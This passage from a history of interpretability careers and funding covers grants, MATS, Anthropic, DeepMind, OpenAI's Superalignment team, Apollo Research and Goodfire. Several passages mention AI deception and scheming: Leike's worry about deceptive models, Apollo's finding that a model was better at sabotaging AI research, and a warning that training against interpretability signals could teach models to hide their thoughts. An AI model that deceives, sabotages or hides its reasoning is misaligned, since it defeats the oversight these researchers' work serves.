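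Parikh thought MATS was doing a vital job, but that its scholars had fewer natural routes than interns did into a job with a manager, because interns already work for an organisation that might hire them. He was puzzled that more organisations didn't run large internship programmes. His best guess was that MATS was much better at running a programme than most of them would be on a first attempt, partly because it often arranged housing and put a lot of effort into the scholars' community.

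### Redwood's programme and the ARENA course

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tried to train a larger group at once. In late 2022 it invited applications for REMIX, a programme in which 30 to 50 people would spend at least a month on mechanistic interpretability that winter. Redwood offered to cover housing and travel and to pay participants, though it didn't state a rate in the announcement. Applicants took programming tests and had an interview. They needed Python and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability, and Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in any science, including economics and biology. Redwood could not promise visas to people from abroad.

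Participants would spend the first week learning Redwood's tools and reproducing known results, and then work in small groups. Each group would try to explain how a language model, probably GPT-2 small, performed a particular task. Redwood's researchers had recently done this for sentences such as "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", which the model completes with "Bob". Redwood told one prospective applicant that staff would direct the work by default, so participants did not need to bring their own research plan.

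Redwood thought it could now supervise so many beginners because it had a new method for checking their work, called causal scrubbing. It had thought that a large group of newcomers would produce unreliable results without a clear standard of evidence. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states exactly which parts of a network she thinks matter and what they do, and the method turns her explanation into a large set of tests. Although the tests can only disprove an explanation, not prove it, Redwood expected them to make reviewing much faster.

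Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, suspected that Redwood had chosen tasks that were unusually easy to explain, and that models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations that no simple explanation can capture. He still guessed that the research would justify its cost, but said that the decision to go ahead also depended on training people and learning how to run large projects. Redwood also said it might hire participants who did valuable research, so the month could serve as a job trial as well as a course.

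The Long-Term Future Fund also gave $4,300 so that David Lindner and Jérémy Scheurer could take part. Because MATS, Redwood and the fund supported the same people at different points, a newcomer could put together a year or so of paid work without an employer.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, used coding exercises to teach the programming that such work requires. It could also help a newcomer stand out. In his case for giving Bloom a grant, Larsen mentioned that a referee had told him Bloom was among the top three participants in ARENA. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that learners should write the code in tutorials like ARENA's themselves, using a language model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand it.

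### Neel Nanda between Anthropic and DeepMind

Nanda worked independently on a grant before joining Google DeepMind, but he had a considerable advantage over most grant recipients because he had already worked at Anthropic under Olah. He describes how he got that job in the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, a podcast interview from his independent period. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge and planned to go into finance, but changed his mind near the end because he thought the risks from AI were important and that he might be able to help. He spent a year on internships at several laboratories. None of the projects quite suited him, but they convinced him that there was important work to do. He then "massively lucked out", as he puts it, with the job at Anthropic, where he helped to reverse-engineer language models when very few people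 had tried.

After leaving Anthropic, he lived on a grant. One of his main research projects was a study of the small network that had learned modular arithmetic. He also built tools and teaching material, including TransformerLens, a software library for examining the insides of language models. Although he had no employer, he was already mentoring other people, and with one of them he worked out how a small network had learned a task from group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies symmetry. At the end of 2022 he published a list of 200 open problems, which gave newcomers a supply of first projects.

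Little of this would have counted as work in an ordinary company job, because companies put their own research ahead of software and lessons for outsiders. Grant funders could pay for it because they didn't need to own the results. People who never had a grant also benefited, since anyone with a computer could download the library and pick a problem.

Nanda told the Future of Life Institute that he was fairly risk-averse and liked a path that felt stable and that other people would understand, so he found it funny that he had ended up living on grants. Friends who worked on similar problems made it easier, but enjoying the research and turning out to be good at it mattered most. His case is some evidence against the idea that people entered interpretability because of the jobs, since he had left a salaried job in the field and carried on with the same research.

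Nanda joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team around early 2023, expecting to be an individual researcher. He had only an undergraduate degree, and told 80,000 Hours that not spending five years on a doctorate was the most important reason he had accomplished so much so early. He also gave a good deal of credit to luck and timing. Interpretability was exciting but tiny when he entered it, and in a field that grows so fast, someone can become one of the most experienced researchers within a few years without being exceptionally good. Later entrants didn't have that timing, but they could copy his methods, and some learned from him directly. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, gave Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda.

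### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, three days before the extended deadline for applications to Redwood's programme. They wrote in an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that they were devastated that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

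The fund had reported $132 million in grants and investments by June. Someone who had left a job because the fund had promised her a year's income might now receive nothing. Researchers who had already spent their stipends on rent could not easily return them. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that some recipients feared they would have to pay the money back, and that some faced an ethical dilemma about having it at all.

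The collapse also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund. Because less money was available overall, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimate that it would have rejected 28 per cent of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standard, assuming that its managers' ratings were consistent. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. The collapse probably explains only part of the rise, because applications had already doubled between late 2021 and 2022.

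The Long-Term Future Fund could therefore fill only part of the gap, and it soon had trouble paying for its own grants. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, about as much as it had been spending each month that spring. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 per cent of the grants that met its higher standard. Open Philanthropy promised to give the fund $2 for every $1 it received from small donors over the next six months, up to a total of $3.5 million. The offer was partly meant to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose money was harder to do without now that the Future Fund was gone.

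Manifund, which grew out of the forecasting company Manifold Markets, brought back regranting in 2023. Manifold had received early money from both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund. Richardson writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Manifund gave experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on promising projects. These budgets were smaller than the Future Fund's, and Manifund published its regrantors' decisions and reasons.

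Its best-known interpretability grant went to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues in late 2023. They wanted to study how structure forms inside a network during training, especially when the network's behaviour changes abruptly. They called this approach developmental interpretability, and four regrantors gave them $143,200 to find out whether it was worth pursuing. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about him than an outside donor could. The team later founded an organisation and raised $500,000 from another philanthropic funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

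Richardson works for Manifund and was appealing for donations, but he thinks the team would probably have found the money elsewhere. He thinks the grant helped by letting them start months earlier and show later funders who had backed them. Hoogland agrees that the early support helped. A quick funding decision matters more to a person without a salary than to a professor, who can keep teaching while she waits.

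### The insecurity of living on grants

Most of the interpretability stipends lasted between four months and a year. A researcher with six months of funding might spend the last two applying for more, and it was risky to start a project that needed a year. She also had no manager or colleagues unless she found them herself. A recent graduate, commenting on an online article that encouraged people to enter interpretability, asked whether it was sensible to commit to it fully. He worried about job security, whether such specialised research would help him get other technical jobs, and entry-level positions that seemed to require engineering experience he didn't have.

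Few people made these decisions, too. One manager's view could determine whether an applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund got six months' income, and the same few people appeared in several roles. Bergal chaired the fund while working for its largest donor. Hubinger taught Hoogland and later helped pay him. John Wentworth, a MATS mentor, received a $180,000 grant from the fund, vouched for Hänni's team when it applied there, and endorsed Hoogland's project. None of this was improper, and people who know an applicant's work are often the best judges of it. But a newcomer whom this group overlooked had few other options, and one who disagreed with its ideas might reasonably have worried about saying so.

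Bergal and colleagues accepted several of these points. In an appendix on how the fund set its stipends, Parikh said that grants often offered less financial security than a full-time job and lacked health insurance, an office and administrative support. He countered that recipients had more flexibility than they would in many organisations. He also said that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company, and that lower stipends would push some of them into those jobs. He did not think the fund was overpaying, because he expected its grants to be smaller than the salaries at many established AI safety organisations.

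Regranting partly answers the complaint about concentrated power, because a person who fails to convince one regrantor can try another. Habryka's support for Turner also shows that a manager could fund work he disagreed with. But this defence is less convincing for beginners. Habryka had several years of Turner's research to judge, while an unknown applicant with unfashionable ideas would have had much less to show him.

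After FTX collapsed, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay people substantially less, so that its money would last longer and projects could better survive another shock. He expected the fund would lose talented people if it did, and he was undecided. Longer grants would have reduced the insecurity, but the fund could not promise them with only about a month's spending in reserve.

A job was the best solution for many recipients. Larsen recommended Bloom's grant but still encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done in an organisation than alone.

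## 2021 to 2024: the frontier laboratories build teams

By the end of 2024, all three frontier laboratories had hired salaried interpretability staff. The teams were small, and the companies rarely published team sizes. Anthropic's team had 18 people in June 2024, one OpenAI manager had led a group of four, and Google DeepMind gave no figure. Much of the evidence about these jobs therefore comes from advertisements, staff profiles and former employees.

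### Anthropic's team before 2024

Olah continued his research programme at Anthropic, which he and his colleagues founded in 2021. His team spent most of its first two years on small models. In December 2021 it published on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* an attempt to reverse-engineer toy transformers, along with exercises for readers, software for interactive diagrams and a description of Garcon, its tool for examining large models. In September 2022 it published a study of superposition in models it had built for the purpose.

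Anthropic could afford this partly because of FTX. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, including about $500 million from his companies. That $500 million was almost four times the total grants and investments the FTX Future Fund had reported by that June. Anthropic hasn't published how much it spent on interpretability, and training language models probably took far more of the money.

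The collapse of FTX affected Anthropic much less than it affected people with unpaid grants, because the company had already received the money in exchange for shares. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold those shares to other investors in 2024. For a newcomer, a job at Anthropic was safer than a promised grant from the Future Fund, even though both depended on the same fortune.

Around July 2023, Anthropic advertised for a few more researchers under the title *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. It asked for a strong record of scientific research "in any field" and some work on interpretability. Applicants had to know Python, and the company wanted people who enjoyed working in teams and could write clearly about their results, including failed experiments. It warned that the field's first textbook was years away. For newcomers, it linked to an introductory essay and a reading list kept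 by a former member of the team.

There were few established interpretability researchers in 2023, so Anthropic had good reason to recruit from other fields. Most of its interpretability team had started out in subjects such as physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience and data visualisation. One had been an astronomer until about a year earlier, and another had paused a doctorate to join. Anthropic compared interpretability with biology and neuroscience, and a biologist used to working out what an unfamiliar structure does would have had relevant experience. She would still have needed to try some interpretability first, for instance by reproducing a published result.

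A physicist could use the free courses, software and lists of open problems to produce a small piece of interpretability research in the evenings, then apply with that and her record in physics. A recent graduate could do the same project but wouldn't have the research record. The advertisement therefore opened the field more to scientists changing subject than to people starting their careers.

Anthropic offered $280,000 to $600,000 a year, plus shares. Even the bottom of that range was $60,000 more than the Long-Term Future Fund's one-year grant to Alexander Turner, who already had a research record. But the company planned to hire only "a few people" over two or three months and then slow down while the team settled, so even if hundreds of people trained for such a job, only a handful might get one.

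### Why larger models needed more engineers

The team's needs changed when it applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model. In October 2023 it published features extracted from a one-layer transformer. In May 2024 it published tens of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger. A month later, Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) said that the company needed more engineers to continue.

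Much of the difficulty came from the data. To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run text through a language model and record its internal activity as training examples. They have to shuffle the recordings first, because otherwise the autoencoder may learn patterns that come only from their order. In the early experiments, all the recordings fitted on one GPU, so shuffling them was easy. For the October 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion recordings of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

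The team's first solution was quick to write but wasteful. It split the work among many jobs (programs running at the same time), each of which produced one part of the shuffled result. The recordings for that part could be anywhere in the dataset, so every job had to read all of it. With 100 jobs, the computers would have read 100 terabytes 100 times. Shuffling eventually took hours and then days, and an experiment couldn't start until it finished.

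Anthropic's engineers replaced this with a method they had adapted from a blog post:

1. Each job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it and deals it out into, say, 100 files.
2. The first file from every job goes into one pile, the second into another, and so on. Each pile holds a hundredth of the data and will become one stretch of the final order.
3. If a pile fits into one machine's memory, the machine shuffles it and the work is done. If not, the jobs repeat the process on that pile.

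Each pass makes the piles 100 times smaller. According to Anthropic, machines that each hold 100 gigabytes need two passes to shuffle 10 terabytes and three to shuffle a petabyte, ten times as much data as the team had in October 2023. After that, the researchers no longer had to think about shuffling.

Engineers also had to collect the passages that researchers read to name features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they needed software to find passages for millions of features in a dataset of 100 million tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. They split the text and the features among many computing jobs. Each job kept the strongest examples it found for its features, plus a random selection of weaker ones, and later jobs combined the results. Another round of jobs then measured how strongly each feature responded to the words around each example.

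That last round was slow at first because the examples for any one feature were scattered across the dataset. The engineers added a step that went through the data once and saved what each group of features needed to a separate file. An engineer who had built search systems or data pipelines at an ordinary software company could do this kind of work without a theory of how language models work.

As sparse autoencoders grew, Anthropic's researchers had to spread a single autoencoder's parameters over several GPUs, according to Strad, the pen name of a graduate who summarised a discussion among them. They also had to judge which code to write quickly and throw away, and which would save enough time later to be worth writing carefully. They valued people who could do many kinds of scientific and engineering work over specialists in one.

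This helps explain why Anthropic didn't separate its engineers from its scientists. Most research ideas fail, so the team built only as much infrastructure as an experiment needed and improved it if the results were good. The same person might write a faster data pipeline one week and use it for an experiment the next. The work would not have suited someone who only built finished systems to a fixed plan.

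In June 2024 the team had 18 members, and the company wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would bring it to at least 25 if nobody left. Members worked in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, and the company would consider remote candidates who could spend about a quarter of their time in an office. The often repeated figure of about 50 members has no published source.

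The managers were meant to take work off the researchers who led the projects. By April 2024 the team had three subteams. Anthropic wrote in *Team Manager, Interpretability* that leading a larger team required research, engineering, project management and people management, which it thought was too much for one person. It preferred to pair a technical lead, who would set the research direction, with a manager who would handle careers, planning and recruitment. Applicants needed at least two years of management experience but could learn about interpretability after being hired. Anthropic was still advertising for an interpretability team manager in November 2024, though it may have filled the earlier posts and wanted another.

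The need for managers showed that the field had begun to offer more ordinary careers. A researcher could move into leading a project, and someone good with people didn't have to be the best scientist in the group. But none of the seven posts was for a beginner. When Redwood trained a few dozen newcomers in the winter of 2022, it wanted people who could explain a small circuit. Eighteen months later, Anthropic was most short of people who had spent years building large computer systems.

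### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's team is harder to date. Summify's *Tom McGrath*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, credits Thomas McGrath with starting it. McGrath writes in his profile for the mentoring programme MATS, *Thomas McGrath*, that he worked at DeepMind from 2019. He studied the insides of language models and of AlphaZero, the company's chess and Go program. He also worked on training data, the quality of the human feedback that language models learn from, and the evaluation of game-playing and other agents. Like Olah at Google Brain, he seems to have had a broader research job that included interpretability.

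McGrath says he left in late 2023, although other accounts give March 2024. He went on to co-found the interpretability start-up Goodfire.

Nanda joined the language model interpretability team as an individual researcher and later led it. A mentor's influence on hiring is easier to see at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. Arthur Conmy worked with Nanda on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and later got a job at Google DeepMind. Smith, Conmy, Nanda and five others wrote a research update from the team. Conmy's case shows that someone could move from a short personal grant to a salaried job at a frontier laboratory, but not how often this happened.

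An author list can omit team members and include outsiders, so the eight names are not a headcount. Still, the team was probably much smaller than the group Nanda had trained. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has trained about 50 alumni of the programme. Even if DeepMind had hired only from among them, most would have had to find work elsewhere.

Until the end of 2024, a newcomer who wanted to reverse-engineer language models would have seen DeepMind as a second large company that paid people to do it. DeepMind is based in London, so she also had an alternative to moving to San Francisco. Nanda grew less hopeful about ambitious interpretability from the middle of 2024, and his team turned to more pragmatic research in 2025.

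### OpenAI rebuilds its team

When Olah's group left for Anthropic, most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped. Several of his colleagues stayed, but most of them moved to other subjects. For a while, OpenAI had few opportunities for people who wanted to work on the circuits agenda, even though it had begun there.

William Saunders, who helped rebuild the work, describes his time at OpenAI in a forum post, *William S's Shortform*. He joined the company's alignment team in 2021 and started on scalable oversight, helping to develop language models that find mistakes in other models' output. He then took up an idea from Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the circuits articles. Cammarata proposed having a language model write explanations of another model's features. Until then, people had mostly written these explanations by hand.

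OpenAI later promoted Saunders to manage a team of four that studied what features do in context. Their work led to the Transformer Debugger, a tool the company released publicly. Saunders had moved from one alignment agenda to another without changing employer, and nothing in his account suggests that he did so because interpretability had more vacancies. He resigned on 15 February 2024. His experience in interpretability evidently didn't confine him to the subject, since by January 2025 he was at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

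By then Saunders's team belonged to Superalignment, a much larger project that OpenAI had announced in July 2023. The company gave itself four years to work out how to align systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the project. OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured, for use over the four years.

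Leike told 80,000 Hours he worried that human feedback would fail once people could no longer judge a model's work, and that a deceptive model could pass for an honest one. Much the same worries were behind Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Leike thought researchers had some advantages in telling deceptive models from honest ones, one of which was that they could look inside the models.

He also said interpretability might need a great deal of computing power, because if researchers had a method that ran automatically over a whole network, they could apply it to the largest model just by using more computing power. The 20 per cent was for the problem as a whole, so other teams might use part of it, but he said it was a large increase on what OpenAI had previously invested in alignment.

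OpenAI recruited much as Anthropic did, from outside alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* told people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that this was their time to switch. OpenAI wanted research engineers, research scientists and research managers. Leike said on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that they were "hiring a lot of people". In December 2023, the engineer and scientist jobs paid $245,000 to $450,000, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team* (2023). The jobs covered several research agendas, and OpenAI didn't publish how many were for interpretability.

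### The Superalignment grants

OpenAI also became a funder. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as income and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline, which Northwestern University's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives as 18 February 2024. Interpretability was one of the topics OpenAI most wanted to fund, along with scalable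 oversight and how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. It suggested that researchers might use a model's internals to build a lie detector.

The fellowship was a good offer for a student. It paid $75,000 in income, or $6,250 a month, which was well within the range of the Long-Term Future Fund's interpretability stipends, and it provided another $75,000 for research.

*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, puts the acceptance rate for the OpenAI grants below 2 per cent, less than half that of the Future Fund's open call. One grant went to a group led by Philip Torr at Oxford. It paid for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research, which used mechanistic interpretability and had formed the core of the proposal.

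Oxford announced the award in November 2024, six months after OpenAI had dissolved the team that the programme was named after.

### What the dissolution did to interpretability jobs

In May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI described this as integrating the group more deeply across its research. The company told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

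*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said that the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. One of them added that nobody had clearly defined the promise, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was "struggling for compute".

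The extent of the harm to interpretability is unclear. Leike had given automated interpretability as an example of work that could use a great deal of computing, so a shortage would have limited it. But Kahn's sources didn't say which projects had been refused GPUs. The team still published some of its interpretability work after it was dissolved. On 6 June, about three weeks after the dissolution, Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, was exploring OpenAI's public browser of GPT-4 features.

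People continued to leave OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future, more general AI and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked with Saunders on using language models to explain neurons. John Schulman also left, although he had become scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work only in May (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*). Kokotajlo wasn't a neutral observer, since he had quit in April because he distrusted the company's leadership, but he knew many of the people. His figures cover all kinds of safety research, and nobody has published a separate count for interpretability.

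Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An interpretability researcher might therefore have kept her salary and even her project but lost the manager and colleagues who had supported it. The loss was more definite for outsiders looking for a job. At least one job board had marked OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Superalignment* position as closed by July 2024. By June 2025 OpenAI was recruiting again, for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* on its Interpretability team, but a newcomer looking for such a job in the second half of 2024 could not have known that it would.

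Experienced staff had more choice. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and Schulman followed in August. Neither was mainly an interpretability researcher, but their moves show that a competing laboratory can give researchers somewhere to go when their employer loses interest in a subject. A beginner who had worked only on a dissolved team might have found the same move much harder.

### Who the advertised jobs were for

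The advertisements from 2023 and 2024 are a better guide to what the companies wanted than to whom they hired. They do make one pattern fairly clear:

| Job | Date | What the company asked for | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research scientist, Anthropic | Around July 2023 | A research record in any field, some interpretability work, Python | $280,000–$600,000 |
| Superalignment engineer or scientist, OpenAI | December 2023 | Strength in machine learning, with no need for alignment experience | $245,000–$450,000 |
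| Interpretability team manager, Anthropic | April 2024 | Two years of management and a willingness to learn the research | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Senior interpretability engineer, Anthropic | June 2024 | Broad engineering skill and an interest in AI safety | Not given in the June post |

The companies mostly wanted people who were already skilled in fields other than interpretability. This is some evidence that laboratory jobs did not draw many researchers away from other alignment agendas, because a physicist or software engineer who joined Anthropic would often have come from outside alignment. The advertisements could still have influenced people who never got the jobs. A student choosing between agent foundations and interpretability might have noticed that a company was offering at least $280,000 for interpretability work, even if it planned to hire only a few people.

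### Why companies paid for the work

The companies documented safety better than any other motive. Anthropic told applicants for the manager's job that interpretability was one of its core research bets on AI safety, and that it wanted to understand what its models were doing so it could judge the risks of releasing them. It chose projects partly with its Responsible Scaling Policy in mind. At the time, the policy committed the company to reaching certain safety milestones before developing or releasing more capable models. At OpenAI, Leike wanted to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Nanda's team at DeepMind hoped to detect deception and monitor models already in use.

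A company benefits from giving safety as its reason, so these statements are not enough on their own. Anthropic's spending is better evidence. The company paid researchers to study toy models for about two years, although the work had produced no product and was unlikely to. A company that cared only about its next release would probably have assigned them other work. But the spending would also make sense for a company that expected a commercial return much later.

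A sincere safety motive also doesn't mean that the research will work. Smith, who was on DeepMind's team but was giving his own opinion, argued that anyone who hopes to use interpretability against deception first has to work out how the algorithms researchers find relate to intentions, because deception is a description of what someone intends. He argued that this relationship isn't obvious.

Anthropic used the Claude 3 Sonnet results to advertise for engineers, in a post it said was written for them. Published research helped the interpretability team find staff. The team plausibly helped the rest of the company recruit too, though this is an inference. Someone worried about AI might be more willing to join a company that trains powerful models if it also employs well-known people who are trying to understand them.

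The evidence for reputation as a motive is similar. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened a feature for it. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird". It showed people who would never read the paper that the features had real effects on the model, and it was good publicity, but no published statement from Anthropic shows that it funded the research for publicity. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing also attracted much attention. The company hired the team, but the computing failed to appear. OpenAI may have made the promise for the sake of its reputation, but a change of priorities or a dispute among its leaders would explain the shortage just as well.

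Product use came later, at least in public. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan might pay for that. His statement doesn't establish that Anthropic had such customers in mind when it hired its first interpretability researchers four years earlier.

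## 2022 to 2026: non-profits and venture-funded companies become employers

In early 2023 the few salaried interpretability jobs outside the frontier laboratories were at organisations such as Redwood Research and Conjecture. By late 2026 there was also Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that investors had valued at $1.25 billion.

Philanthropists and venture investors funded the new employers. The philanthropists wanted research that would make AI safer and didn't need a financial return. Venture investors wanted their shares to become more valuable, so a company that took their money had to find customers for interpretability.

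### Conjecture and Leap Labs

Connor Leahy and his co-founders started Conjecture in London in 2022. The company raised money from investors and planned to sell products, but it also paid people to do alignment research, including interpretability. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two Conjecture colleagues published early evidence that a sparse autoencoder could separate concepts whose representations overlap in a network. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who had been living on grants, took up the method, and Sharkey became a co-author of their paper.

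In 2023 Conjecture turned to its own agenda, cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. Sharkey left. Evidently, a job at a young company didn't guarantee that a researcher could keep working on the same subject there, even while the company survived.

Jessica Rumbelow relied on philanthropy instead. After her MATS project on strings of text that make language models behave strangely, she started Leap Labs, an interpretability organisation, with a $230,000 grant. At the rate of Joseph Bloom's six-month grant, that would have paid two people for a little over a year, with nothing left for computing or an office. A founder in her position could offer hardly anyone a secure job and would have had to look for more money almost immediately.

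### Apollo Research

Sharkey later co-founded Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and other philanthropic funders. Its evaluations team tested how models behave, and its interpretability team worked on ways of looking inside them. Both teams were concerned with AI systems that deceive their developers.

By early 2025 Sharkey's team was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to break up a network's weights, the fixed numbers that produce its activity, into parts that each do one job. Sparse autoencoders break up the activity instead. Parameter decomposition is basic research with no obvious customer, but when Sharkey and some of his colleagues left Apollo in 2025, they continued it at Goodfire, a venture-funded company. Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* that June.

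It isn't clear whether Apollo had already decided to end or shrink its interpretability work, or whether the work shrank because they left. Apollo's evaluations, however, had found regular users. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models, made around the time the models were released. (A model is scheming if it secretly pursues aims that its developers would reject.) In February 2026, for example, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It scored nearly perfectly on the test tasks and did better than the people Apollo compared it with. The same month, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

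A laboratory that is about to release a model needs evidence about its safety within weeks. Behavioural tests can provide some in that time, but parameter decomposition was far from able to. This may explain why evaluations prospered at Apollo, though Apollo has not given this reason. According to Apollo Research, by November 2026 it also had governance staff, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had testified before the US Senate. It was still hiring people to study deceptive AI, but a newcomer who wanted to reverse-engineer networks had better prospects at Goodfire.

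### Goodfire's founders and first product

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, two of Goodfire's three founders, previously worked at RippleMatch, a company that used AI to help people find jobs. Ho founded it in 2016, and Balsam was its founding engineer. According to a profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, which is run by an investment firm, both left in 2023 because they had come to see the risks from AI as the most important problem to work on.

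That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, that safety start-ups could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring in money that safety research couldn't otherwise reach. He also thought that companies that solved short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle long-term ones. That depends on how similar the problems are. A bank that wants a chatbot to stop inventing account details may be satisfied with a filter, or it may pay for research that also helps to detect deception.

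The third founder, Tom McGrath, had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. After leaving, he joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists who are deciding what to do next, and wrote a document setting out ideas much like Ho's and Balsam's. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024. Two months later, before the company had a product, Lightspeed Venture Partners led its $7 million seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment. The round was about 30 times the size of the Leap Labs grant.

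Goodfire released its first product, Ember, in December 2024. To make it, the company trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's publicly released language model. Customers could search the resulting features and turn them up or down while the model was answering. Customers who didn't know which features they needed could supply one set of conversations showing the behaviour they wanted and another showing what they wanted to avoid, and Ember would pick out the features that differed between the two.

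Some of the suggested uses were ordinary. Customers could sort tweets by how strongly they activated features for sarcasm, or have the model look up extra information only when a feature for a certain brand activated. They could also suppress features about celebrities, so that the model would still recognise Brad Pitt but describe him only as "a very interesting character".

Customers paid $1.90 per million tokens to use the large Llama model through Ember and $0.35 for a smaller one. Contrary Research also reports a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the large model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed several such customers to pay for one experienced researcher. It could have raised the limit or negotiated special contracts, but sales on the published terms were unlikely to support a large research team.

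People did at least want to try Goodfire's tools. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used them at a hackathon in November 2024, and the early partners for Ember were the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the AI testing company Haize Labs, and Apollo. Apollo therefore used Goodfire's product before some Apollo researchers joined Goodfire.

### The later rounds and the search for customers

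Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's second funding round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning neural networks into systems people can understand and steer. Anthropic invested $1 million, 2 per cent of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news story relaying reporting by the technology publication The Information. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, and the endorsement may have been worth more to Goodfire than the money.

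In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million funding round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic organisation had helped fund OpenAI's Superalignment grants. The round was more than ten times the total of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards.

By this time Goodfire was selling something broader than access to Llama's features. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform that Goodfire's staff and a customer use together to examine and change the customer's own model. One of the platform's two main purposes is to help developers control what a model learns, for instance by detecting an unwanted behaviour inside the model and using that signal in further training. Goodfire says this method halved one language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. That result is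 attractive to business customers, but Paul Christiano had warned that this kind of training might teach a model to hide its thoughts.

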